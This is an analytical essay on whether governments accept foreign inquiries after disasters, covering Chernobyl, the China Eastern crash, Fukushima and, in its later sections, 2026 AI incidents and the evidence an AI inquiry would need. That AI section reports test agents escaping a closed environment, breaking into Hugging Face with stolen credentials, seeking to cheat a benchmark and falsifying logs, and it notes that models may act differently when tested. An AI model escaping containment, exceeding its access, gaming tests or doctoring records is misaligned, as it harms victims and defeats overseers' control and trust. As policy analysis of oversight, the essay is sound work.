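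Blix thought this change in Soviet politics was important. *Mr Renton's Call on Dr Hans Blix* (Henderson, 1986), a British official's note of a meeting in November 1986, records Blix's view that Moscow would not have cooperated like this even three years earlier. Blix also thought that the IAEA's early visit had helped the Soviet authorities reassure their own people. He needed good relations with Moscow, so his judgment may have been generous, but he had dealt with its officials directly. If he was right, the same accident under an earlier leader would have led to much less openness, so the severity of the accident cannot be the main explanation for Soviet cooperation.

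### Reporting is not the same as accepting an inquiry

Chernobyl is good evidence that a disaster can make an implicated state explain itself to foreigners. Within four months, Soviet officials went from silence to a detailed public explanation that admitted serious failings. The case also counts against a simple version of the hardening account, in which blame makes a government steadily more secretive.

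Chernobyl is much stronger evidence that an implicated state will report abroad than that it will accept an inquiry. INSAG received mostly summaries prepared by the Soviets, along with some original data. Moscow admitted more fault than Beijing did, and its experts had no formal veto over INSAG's findings, unlike the Chinese members of the joint study in Wuhan. But in some respects Moscow granted less access. China let WHO's team walk through the Huanan market and question staff at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, while no outsider chose which records or witnesses to examine at Chernobyl.

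The Soviet Union let the IAEA inspect some of its nuclear sites under an agreement signed in 1985, before the accident. In February 1987 Blix announced that Moscow would open two more, a reactor at Byeloyarsk and a store for used fuel at Novovoronezh, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). These inspections were for verification at sites Moscow had chosen to open, and they did not let the IAEA investigate who was responsible for Chernobyl.

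## Two inquiries under other conditions: the 2022 China Eastern crash and the Fukushima water release

China Eastern Airlines flight 5735 crashed in the southern region of Guangxi on 21 March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. Beijing had refused the second phase of WHO's COVID-19 origins study eight months earlier, but it let American government investigators help examine the crash, even though a Chinese company might be to blame. Unlike the search for the virus's origin, the crash investigation began under detailed international rules that China had accepted long before. During the same years, Japan planned to release treated radioactive water from the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant into the Pacific, and this time Beijing demanded access so that its own scientists could take samples there.

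### What Annex 13 requires

The Chicago Convention of 1944 is the main treaty on international civil aviation. Its Article 26 obliges a country to hold an inquiry into an accident, and its Annex 13 sets out how. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex. The annex's standards bind every member state that has not formally notified ICAO that its own practices differ.

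The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, but other countries can take part. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can join when the aircraft was designed or made in the United States, is registered there, or was flown by an American operator. The lead country must notify the NTSB, which may then appoint an "accredited representative" and bring advisers from the manufacturers and the Federal Aviation Administration. They receive information from the investigation and offer advice, but the lead country controls what information is released to the public.

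*Silence as Risk* (Stovold, Wilson and Bond, 2026), an analysis by three lawyers, says the investigating country must publish a final report as soon as possible and, where practicable, within 12 months. If it misses that date, it must issue regular interim statements on its progress and any safety problems it has found. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and Annex 13 says explicitly that its purpose is not to apportion blame or liability.

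WHO and China had to negotiate most of these matters from scratch in 2020. Under Annex 13, foreign experts can take part without anyone accusing the host of anything, because which countries may send them depends on who made the aircraft. The terms also favour the host, which leads the investigation and decides when to publish.

### The recorders in Washington

The aircraft was a Boeing 737-800, so the United States had a claim to take part in the investigation. Reuters' *U.S. names investigator as representative to China Boeing 737-800 crash probe* (2022) reported that the NTSB named its accredited representative on the day of the crash, and that Boeing, the engine maker General Electric and the Federal Aviation Administration supplied advisers. The Americans needed visas, which China had granted by 29 March despite its strict pandemic quarantine rules. They left for China on 1 April, 11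 days after the crash. By comparison, WHO's international team reached Wuhan almost eight months after the Assembly resolution that led to its visit.

KEYT, an American television station, reported that China also sent both of the aircraft's recorders to the NTSB's laboratory in Washington. One stored flight data, such as the position of the controls, and the other stored cockpit sound. The NTSB describes reading recorders as help that a country may choose to use, so China did more than let the Americans observe.

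The impact had badly damaged both recorders. Fear of Landing's *Fuel Switches in the Cutoff Position on China Eastern flight 5735* says the sound was "completely unintelligible" until engineers straightened bent pins one at a time under a microscope. They then recovered all four audio channels at excellent quality. Six people from the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), the regulator in charge of the investigation, worked on the recorders with four NTSB engineers, according to Fliegerfaust's aviation blog article *China Eastern MU5735*. The NTSB finished its report on the data on 1 July 2022. It gave the CAAC all the audio and kept no copy, which is normal practice, but it kept its flight data files to help with the final report.

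On the scale of access, this was the most revealing raw data available. Investigators from the United States, China's main rival, learned what had happened in the cockpit at the same time as their Chinese colleagues. The joint team in Wuhan never had comparable access to the first patients' records, so a general unwillingness to show foreigners sensitive material cannot explain both cases.

The two cases differed in more than the treaty. When the crash investigation began, a fault in the American aircraft was as plausible a cause as the actions of the Chinese crew, which gave Beijing a reason to want a thorough technical answer. Beijing also needed help with the recorders. All the victims were Chinese, so no foreign government was seeking compensation for its citizens. And the time and place of the crash were known, whereas nobody could say where the pandemic had started.

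### What China published

Chinese officials had promised transparency, according to AirlineGeeks' *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security Concerns*. The CAAC met its first deadline by issuing preliminary findings on 20 April 2022. Investigators had found nothing abnormal about the aircraft, the crew or the weather, and had not determined a cause (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2022).

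In May 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American officials thought someone in the cockpit had crashed the aircraft on purpose. After that, the CAAC published very little. On the eve of the first anniversary it issued three paragraphs, carried by Astro Awani, which said the investigation was continuing because the accident was "very complicated and extremely rare". AsiaOne's *4 years after deadly China Eastern plane crash, investigators offer no answers* reports that the CAAC issued another short update in March 2024 but none for the 2025 and 2026 anniversaries. The CAAC had also complained that speculation about the crash had "gravely misled the public".

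A document that circulated on Chinese social media in 2025 gave a different explanation. In it, the CAAC told a citizen who had requested information that releasing a progress report might endanger national security and social stability. Deutsche Welle could not confirm that the document was authentic. The Straits Times' *Probe into fatal China Eastern plane crash points to a deliberate fuel cutoff*, published in May 2026, also says only that the authorities had "reportedly" cited national security. The CAAC did not answer the newspaper's questions.

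The public learned more because of an American law. Annex 13 bars foreign participants from disclosing an investigation's findings without the lead country's consent, but the United States had notified ICAO that it would not fully comply. The American law, reproduced in ICAO's *United States SIP practices*, requires the NTSB to release its records of a foreign investigation when the final report comes out or two years after the accident, whichever comes first.

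Sathya Silva, a senior NTSB investigator, warned the CAAC about this just before the second anniversary. Her email, *Fwd* (Silva, 2024), is in a copy of the released files that someone outside the agency posted online. She wrote that the NTSB would prefer the CAAC to release any data in its own final report, and asked whether that report was imminent. Lin Hang, who ran accident investigations at the CAAC, asked for an online meeting. The NTSB blacked out much of the rest of his reply.

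No report followed. In January 2026 a Chinese citizen asked the NTSB for its files, and the agency released them at the end of April. They show that both engines' fuel switches moved to the cutoff position while the aircraft cruised at about 29,000 feet. Someone then pushed it into a dive and a full roll. In an Associated Press report in the San Mateo Daily Journal, former NTSB investigator Jeff Guzzetti said the back-and-forth movement of the control wheel looked like a struggle to him, but he called the evidence inconclusive.

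The flight data cannot show which of the three pilots moved the switches, or why, and they stop at 26,000 feet, when the recorder lost power. The voice recorder kept running on its battery, but only the Chinese authorities can release the recording. In 2026, more than four years after the crash, the CAAC had not published a final report.

### Access without publication

Annex 13 helped foreign investigators gain access, but it did not get the findings published. The order of events fits the idea that a state shares less as it becomes more likely to be blamed. The CAAC was fairly open while the cause was unknown, and it published less once the flight recorder data pointed towards the crew of a state-owned airline. The CAAC also had its own stake in the findings, since it regulates the airlines whose accidents it investigates. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows when officials decided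 to withhold the report, or whether they were protecting the airline, the regulator or public calm.

Many other countries are also late to publish final crash reports. Stovold and her colleagues cite industry figures showing that only 57 per cent of 269 accidents between 2018 and 2023 had led to a published final report. They say the causes of delay include criminal proceedings, national security, a shortage of experts and the involvement of state bodies in the accident. Governments also dislike findings that a pilot of their national airline killed the passengers. American investigators attributed the 1999 crash of an EgyptAir flight to the actions of a relief first officer, and Fliegerfaust notes that Egypt's authorities never accepted the finding.

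The secrecy may even help the system work, because a government risks little by admitting foreign experts if it expects them to stay silent until it chooses to publish. The American release of 2026 weakened that expectation. It served the victims' families and other airlines, but a Chinese official might now hesitate to send a damaged recorder to Washington.

In March 2026, ICAO's council amended Annex 13 to address the problem of states investigating themselves. The amendment suggests that a country with a conflict of interest hand the investigation to another state or a regional body, or invite outsiders to observe it. It also makes clear that investigators must have unrestricted access to the evidence. These changes will apply from 23 November 2028. Handing over the investigation and inviting observers are both optional, and the amendment contains no sanctions, so an implicated state will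 still be able to run the investigation itself and withhold the results.

### China's objections over Fukushima

In the Fukushima dispute, Japan was the country under review and China was the outside party. Since the nuclear accident of March 2011, water used to cool melted fuel at the plant has become contaminated. The operator, TEPCO, filters out most of the radioactive substances but cannot readily remove tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that becomes part of the water. In April 2021 the Japanese government approved a plan to dilute the treated water and release it into the sea over about three decades, and asked the IAEA to review the plan.

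The IAEA reported on 4 July 2023 that Japan's plan to release the water was consistent with international safety standards and that the effect on people and the environment would be negligible. The agency had much better access than it did after Chernobyl. It set up an office at the site, its staff visited the plant repeatedly, and laboratories in several countries tested water samples.

China's foreign ministry called the report hasty and said it did not fully reflect the views of all the experts involved, one of whom was Chinese. It objected that Japan had asked the IAEA to assess only a discharge into the sea, not other ways of disposing of the water. It also doubted that TEPCO's filters would work reliably for decades, and argued that the tests were not truly independent because TEPCO had collected the samples.

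Some of this criticism was fair. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, wrote in the report that it neither recommended nor endorsed Japan's policy. Laboratories abroad can check the analysis of a sample, but if the operator chose the sample, they cannot tell whether it is representative. IAEA staff had watched TEPCO take samples, which made tampering harder but did not let foreign scientists choose what to test. The objection does not show that the water was dangerous, and Beijing produced no measurements that contradicted the agency's.

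Beijing demanded long-term international monitoring with the full participation of Japan's neighbours. When the discharge began on 24 August 2023, China banned all Japanese seafood. It had been the largest foreign market for that seafood, so the ban was costly. Japan pointed out that Chinese nuclear plants release more tritium in normal operation than Fukushima would. China replied that the comparison was misleading because the Fukushima water had been in contact with melted fuel.

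### Sampling and seafood

A Chinese scientist joined an IAEA sampling mission near Fukushima in October 2023, with scientists from Canada and South Korea. Beijing wanted more, and after talks between the two governments' experts, Japan and China announced an understanding on 20 September 2024. Japan agreed to wider long-term monitoring under the IAEA, covering the main stages of the discharge. China and other concerned countries could take samples independently and compare their laboratories' results. In return, China would gradually resume imports of seafood that met its standards.

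Chinese scientists sampled seawater near the plant that October and again in February 2025, the second time with colleagues from South Korea and Switzerland. The Chinese authorities reported nothing abnormal. At the end of June 2025, China reopened its market to seafood from 37 of Japan's 47 prefectures, leaving out Fukushima and nine others.

In early November 2025 Japan sent China its first shipment of scallops under the new rules. On 7 November Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could create a situation in which Japan might use force. Less than two weeks later, Beijing stopped the imports again. Its foreign ministry said Japan had failed to supply promised technical documents, but also that Takaichi's remarks had angered the Chinese public so much that Japanese seafood would have no market. The timing suggests that the dispute over Taiwan mattered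 more than the missing documents.

Up to that point, the episode had quite closely followed the hopeful account of crises, in which a state under scrutiny faces a visible cost and allows more access. But Japan was already open to outside review, having asked for one two years before it released any water. It also had good reason to expect that the new samples would support its case. And it kept the monitoring under the IAEA, so China gained no separate right to inspect the plant.

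### What Beijing asked of Japan and what it allowed in Wuhan

| | What China sought from Japan | What China allowed in Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Chinese scientists would take and test their own | Chinese teams collected the samples and reported most of the results |
| Duration | Long-term monitoring | A four-week visit in 2021 and no second phase |
| Foreign participants | All countries with a stake, China among them | Experts chosen by WHO, with China's agreement |
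| Scope | Other ways to dispose of the water, as well as the discharge | No laboratory audits |
| The international experts' report | Not enough to justify going ahead | A conclusion that everyone should respect |

China complained that the IAEA had worked from material selected by Japan, much as foreign governments had complained that the outside experts in the Wuhan joint study had worked from material selected by China. Beijing treated this as a reason for independent sampling in Japan but not at home. Its earlier demand for an investigation of Fort Detrick had shown the same preference for scrutiny abroad.

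Chinese officials could answer, with some justification, that the cases are too different to compare. Japan admitted that it was releasing radioactive water into the sea and disputed only the harm. A leak from a Wuhan laboratory was a conjecture, and agreeing to an audit might have seemed to make it more credible. The monitoring at Fukushima is also closer to verification than to an inquiry, because it covers a planned activity that Japan can adjust or stop.

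Seawater is also far easier to share than evidence about the first patients. Scientists can return later for more samples, and can take some without entering Japan, but they can't go back to December 2019 to take more blood samples. By letting foreign scientists test the water, Japan risks a bad reading, whereas opening a laboratory's files could expose much more.

These differences justify only part of the gap. Several of WHO's requests did not depend on the laboratory theory. For example, China could have let foreign laboratories test some of Wuhan's stored blood donations, much as it wanted its own laboratories to test water from Fukushima. Its doubts about samples chosen by the host country applied at least as strongly to Wuhan, where outsiders had fewer ways to check.

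Beijing's view of how much independence an investigation needs therefore seems to depend a good deal on whether China is the accused. The United States, which has kept its own intelligence from WHO, is similarly inconsistent. In the September 2024 understanding, however, China accepted independent sampling and comparisons between laboratories as a proper way to settle a safety dispute. A government seeking similar access in China could quote those terms, although Beijing would probably reply that they apply only to Fukushima.

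## The AI incidents of 2026 and what an AI inquiry would ask of China

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. The breach is the closest so far to the kind of event that some writers expect to change governments' minds about outside scrutiny. But both companies were American and China was not involved, so the breach tested American openness more than China's.

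### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to 星岛头条's *AI失控︱OpenAI旗下AI代理自行入侵初创公司* (2026), a report from Hong Kong, the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model, and had deliberately lowered their safeguards. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw. They targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of material on the benchmark and entered its systems, partly by using stolen credentials.

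Reuters reconstructed the timing, which 观察者网's *中国AI成功救场后，OpenAI才发觉自家模型闯祸了* (2026) relayed to Chinese readers. The agents first tried to escape on about 9 July, and the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but did not know whose. OpenAI staff found clues in their own logs on 18 or 19 July, and the company admitted responsibility on 21 July. Hugging Face had already called the FBI before OpenAI contacted it. OpenAI said the Reuters story contained inaccuracies but did not identify any.

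Hugging Face carried out the first investigation itself. Its security team had more than 17,000 records of the attack, but the safety filters on American commercial models blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on its own servers and finished in hours what would normally take days. The team learned what the attacker had done, but not who was responsible.

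OpenAI and Hugging Face then began a joint investigation, according to 星岛头条, and OpenAI told law enforcement and government agencies about the breach. It called the attack unprecedented and said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would eventually publish a technical report. The first reports described a single agent, but VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 had broken in. OpenAI said the agents were looking for ways to cheat on the benchmark.

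OpenAI held the agents' logs, so it could presumably decide what its advisers saw, much as Chinese officials controlled what WHO's team saw in Wuhan. The FBI can seek court orders for evidence, but it would not comment on the case. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation, according to Axios.

OpenAI had good reason to cooperate. Hugging Face had disclosed the incident publicly and kept its own records, so a misleading account from OpenAI would have been risky. Moscow likewise could not deny an accident at Chernobyl once Sweden had measured the fallout. OpenAI was also dealing with another American company. Nobody has reported that OpenAI or the US government let a foreign government investigate.

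Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal, according to VOA. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models, though these took place in controlled tests and caused no known harm. Verification by an American ally is little evidence of whether either company would admit Chinese inspectors after an accident.

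### How China reacted

Chinese state media treated the breach as an American embarrassment. A Global Times columnist wrote on 22 July that an AI system had run out of control in the United States and that China had come to the rescue. He presented the breach as a rebuttal to an OpenAI executive who had recently warned that Chinese open models were dangerous. He also credited GLM-5.2 with defusing the intrusion, which seems to overstate its role, since Hugging Face said it had used the model to analyse records of the attack.

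Scholars in Beijing were more constructive. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the breach showed why countries need to cooperate when AI fails unexpectedly. Xiao worries that one government will mistake another's accident for an attack. If an AI system disrupts a foreign network when trust is low, officials may have only hours to decide whether it was deliberate. Xiao suggests that agencies in both countries name emergency contacts and that a technical working group meet regularly to discuss testing and incident reporting.

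Dong Ting, a fellow at the same centre, responded to the British findings in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). Dong accused American institutions of using the language of safety to protect American companies and shut out competitors, but also wrote that an open safety pledge, however sincere, gives Washington little reassurance without external verification. Dong proposed that third parties run tests that others can repeat, and that AI systems keep records that nobody can alter undetected. Modern cryptography could let a developer prove to outsiders that something had happened without revealing the model's weights.

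Such records would be very useful to an inquiry. But Dong was proposing verification that governments design jointly and in advance, and a scholar's article does not commit Beijing to anything. "Jointly designed" verification could also give China the kind of control it had over the joint study in Wuhan.

Neither the columnist nor the two scholars called for an international inquiry into OpenAI. Beijing had made similar demands before, for an investigation of Fort Detrick in 2021 and for independent sampling at Fukushima. But the breach had done no reported harm in China, and asking to inspect American AI companies would have invited a request to inspect Chinese ones.

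By late November 2026, nobody had publicly traced a comparable accident to a Chinese developer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, but that is deliberate misuse by people, not an accident. Chinese developers may have had fewer accidents, perhaps because they run fewer tests of this kind or have less capable agents. They may also disclose less. The American incidents became public because a developer, a victim or a government tester announced them, and a Chinese company that did the same would risk trouble with its government as well as its customers. The lack of a known case is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred.

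### The incident channel

At their Beijing summit in May, two months before the breach, Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI. On the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that officials were already planning a meeting. The breach cannot have started the dialogue, though it may have made it more urgent. Chinese commentators said Washington had wanted the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand in AI, Asia Times (2026) reported.

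Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led economic talks in New York on 20 September that also covered AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with Trump's preferred term for AI, in which the governments would exchange views on risks and benefits. The announcement, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), said the next exchange would take place by November.

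The channel is the part most likely to have been influenced by the breach, since the two governments agreed to it two months afterwards. But the Greek outlet InfoCom pointed out that the White House did not say when it would open, which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an autonomous agent entering websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The OpenAI agents would have met Triolo's test if they had entered a Chinese system, but might not have met Chan's.

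Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* had proposed a standing body that would do more than pass on warnings. It would be modelled partly on the talks that the two countries' armed forces hold about encounters at sea, and one of its four functions would be consultation and review after an incident. Officials could use such a review to ask for logs or explanations. That would bring it closer to an inquiry than anything the two governments announced, though both would still have to agree to answer.

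### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. The Korea Times had understood the promised exchange to mean this meeting. If that is right, the exchange took place on time. On 10 November, Bessent had said that the summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the governments to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Published accounts of the summit describe no separate session of officials or experts and do not report that the incident channel had opened.

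The main result concerned military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself. The Chinese wording was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi had urged both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on guardrails, but neither Bessent's remarks nor Xinhua's report confirms it.

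A promise about military decisions goes beyond talking and notification, because it limits what each government may do. But Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. Nothing the two governments have announced would let one of them, or an international body, examine a model, a log or a company after an accident. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

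Xi and Trump met despite the rivalry between their countries. Xiao had advised against new technology restrictions just before a dialogue, yet the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips three days before the summit. China threatened countermeasures. Xi still hugged Trump at the airport, and China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. But Beijing gives up little by holding talks, so they are poor evidence of what it would let foreigners see.

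### Planning for emergencies at home

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi urged countries to prepare for AI emergencies by setting up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, according to Xiao. He spoke the day after Hugging Face announced the breach and four days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, so his speech was probably not a response to either.

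These were aims for every country, and Xiao's summary of the speech includes no details of who in China would take charge, what companies would have to report or when foreign governments would hear of it. Xiao also thinks both governments still need to build a good deal of capacity, because most of the people who understand advanced AI work for companies and universities, while officials have the authority to act. Triolo said that before either government can use the incident channel to warn the other, it needs rules that make its own large AI companies report serious incidents.

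A domestic reporting system could help a later inquiry by making companies keep their records. It would also give the government those records within hours. The disease-reporting network that China built after SARS gave WHO no right to the underlying data. A similar system for AI incidents could make the Chinese government much better informed without giving anyone else more information.

### What investigators would need

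An inquiry into an AI accident would look for four main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it could show | Why the developer might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The instructions the model received, the tools it used and the systems it entered | They may contain customers' data or reveal weak security |
| Model weights | Whether the same model does the same thing again under the same conditions | Anyone with a copy can run the model |
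| Training records | Where the behaviour came from, such as a reward for passing tests by any means | They contain the methods and data that rivals most want |
| Interviews with staff | Who knew of the danger and who decided to go ahead | Staff could face dismissal, lawsuits or prosecution |

Investigators could sometimes test a model without having their own copy of the weights. The developer could run the tests on its own machines while investigators watched, although they would need proof that the developer was using the right model. Dong also warns that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Investigators might therefore learn very little from a clean result after an accident.

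Several leading Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download them and run them, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Chatham House's argument that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights does not apply to these models, and foreign investigators could test one without Beijing's consent. The test would be less useful if a user had modified the model before the accident. Investigators could not run such a test on a model that its developer had never released, such as one of the models in the OpenAI breach.

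Training records may be harder to obtain. American officials and companies suspect that some Chinese developers trained their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. In July, 星岛头条 ran a headline about a White House accusation that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had stolen Anthropic's technology and obtained Nvidia chips in breach of the rules. A company with something to hide about its data or chips would want to keep investigators away from its training records even if its training had nothing to do with the accident. Wuhan's market regulators had a similar reason to be wary of questions about live animals, whether or not an animal had started the pandemic. In either case, refusing to cooperate would be weak evidence of having caused the disaster.

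### How an AI inquiry differs from a search for a virus

A developer can give exact copies of a log to several laboratories at once and keep the original. Investigators may also be able to rerun the model, which they cannot do with the outbreak of December 2019. An AI inquiry that begins a year late could therefore still succeed if the developer preserves the model and all its records. Delay mattered more in Wuhan because the city's blood centre did not keep its samples indefinitely.

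Records are also easy to alter or delete. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. So investigators would have to question the records even if they trusted the company.

One common defence against tampering is to give each log entry a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code. If anyone later changes an entry, the codes no longer match. If an outside body regularly receives the latest code, the developer cannot rewrite the whole log unnoticed either. But the developer has to set this up before the accident, and the codes cannot recover events that no one recorded.

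Even a victim's complete records may not show whose model carried out the attack. Hugging Face had thousands of records of the attack but learned the attacker's identity from OpenAI. If OpenAI had deleted its logs and said nothing, the FBI might have taken months to find the source, or might have accused the wrong country.

Beijing may find it easier to manage blame for an AI incident than for the outbreak in Wuhan. OpenAI accepted responsibility within days of finding the clues, and the US government did not have to admit a mistake. Beijing could also let a private company take the blame, much as it contained the damage from SARS by dismissing officials. This would make it easier to let in foreign experts. The approach would work less well if the model belonged to the armed forces or if a regulator had approved it.

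Secrecy would be a bigger obstacle. A virology institute's records might embarrass a government, but an AI company's records could also help a competitor catch up or show a foreign army how to attack the system. Beijing and Washington would both have a legitimate reason to refuse access, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether either was protecting a secret or hiding a fault.

### Three hypothetical incidents

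The cases below apply the earlier evidence to hypothetical accidents. They describe what seems plausible, without estimating how probable any of them is.

**An American model harms China.** Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and shuts down computers at several hospitals in a Chinese city. The closest earlier case is the Fukushima water release, in which China was the outsider and wanted its own scientists to take samples. Beijing would probably ask for the company's logs and object to any review the company organised.

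China would have something to trade, because its hospitals would hold half of the evidence. The two governments might exchange raw data about the attack, perhaps after first exchanging summaries. But Chinese officials might fear that the hospitals' records would show American spies how to enter other Chinese networks, and Trump has made clear that he does not want to share America's lead in AI. China seems unlikely to get access to the model's weights or an audit of the company. Other governments could later cite whatever China obtained when they wanted access to a Chinese company, but Beijing did not offer in Wuhan what it demanded over Fukushima.

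**A Chinese model harms other countries.** Suppose an agent from a Chinese company disrupts bank payments across Southeast Asia, and records on the banks' servers point clearly to the company. If the damage were small, the closest precedent would be the SARS infections at a Beijing laboratory in 2004. The Chinese government could run the investigation, let foreign experts help, publish a finding of negligence and punish a few managers.

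If the accident killed many people and Washington demanded an audit, the dispute would look more like the one in July 2021. China would probably offer summaries at first. It might agree to a joint study if it had a say over the team and the findings, and visitors might then see selected logs on a screen in a Chinese office. The banks could give investigators raw data from their own servers without asking China, an advantage WHO never had with the patients in Wuhan. China seems unlikely to let investigators choose what to examine, and even less likely to accept an audit.

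Agreeing on rules before an accident could improve this. American investigators took part in the China Eastern crash investigation under Annex 13, whose terms China had accepted long before the crash. No comparable agreement exists for AI, and one would be much harder to negotiate after the banks had failed.

**The source is disputed.** Suppose an unknown person modifies a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on an American company's servers in a third country, and the model cuts off electricity in several places. Washington blames the Chinese developer, Beijing blames the American server company, and both suspect a deliberate attack. This case most resembles the search for the origin of COVID-19. Each government would expect an inquiry to help its rival, and neither could be sure what the investigators would find.

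China would probably offer only summaries, such as a developer's statement that it had followed the rules. The United States might offer little more. But no single government would hold all the evidence. Investigators could start with the electricity companies, the country hosting the servers and the public version of the model, each of which might yield raw data. WHO did something similar in Italy, where researchers shared samples they controlled.

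The incident channel would matter most in this case, because officials would need to know within hours whether they faced an accident or an attack. Melanie Sisson of Brookings put accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks with AI into separate categories, but at first nobody would know which had happened. If one government said the agent was not its own, the other would have no way to check, because the channel, as announced, includes no right to see the logs.
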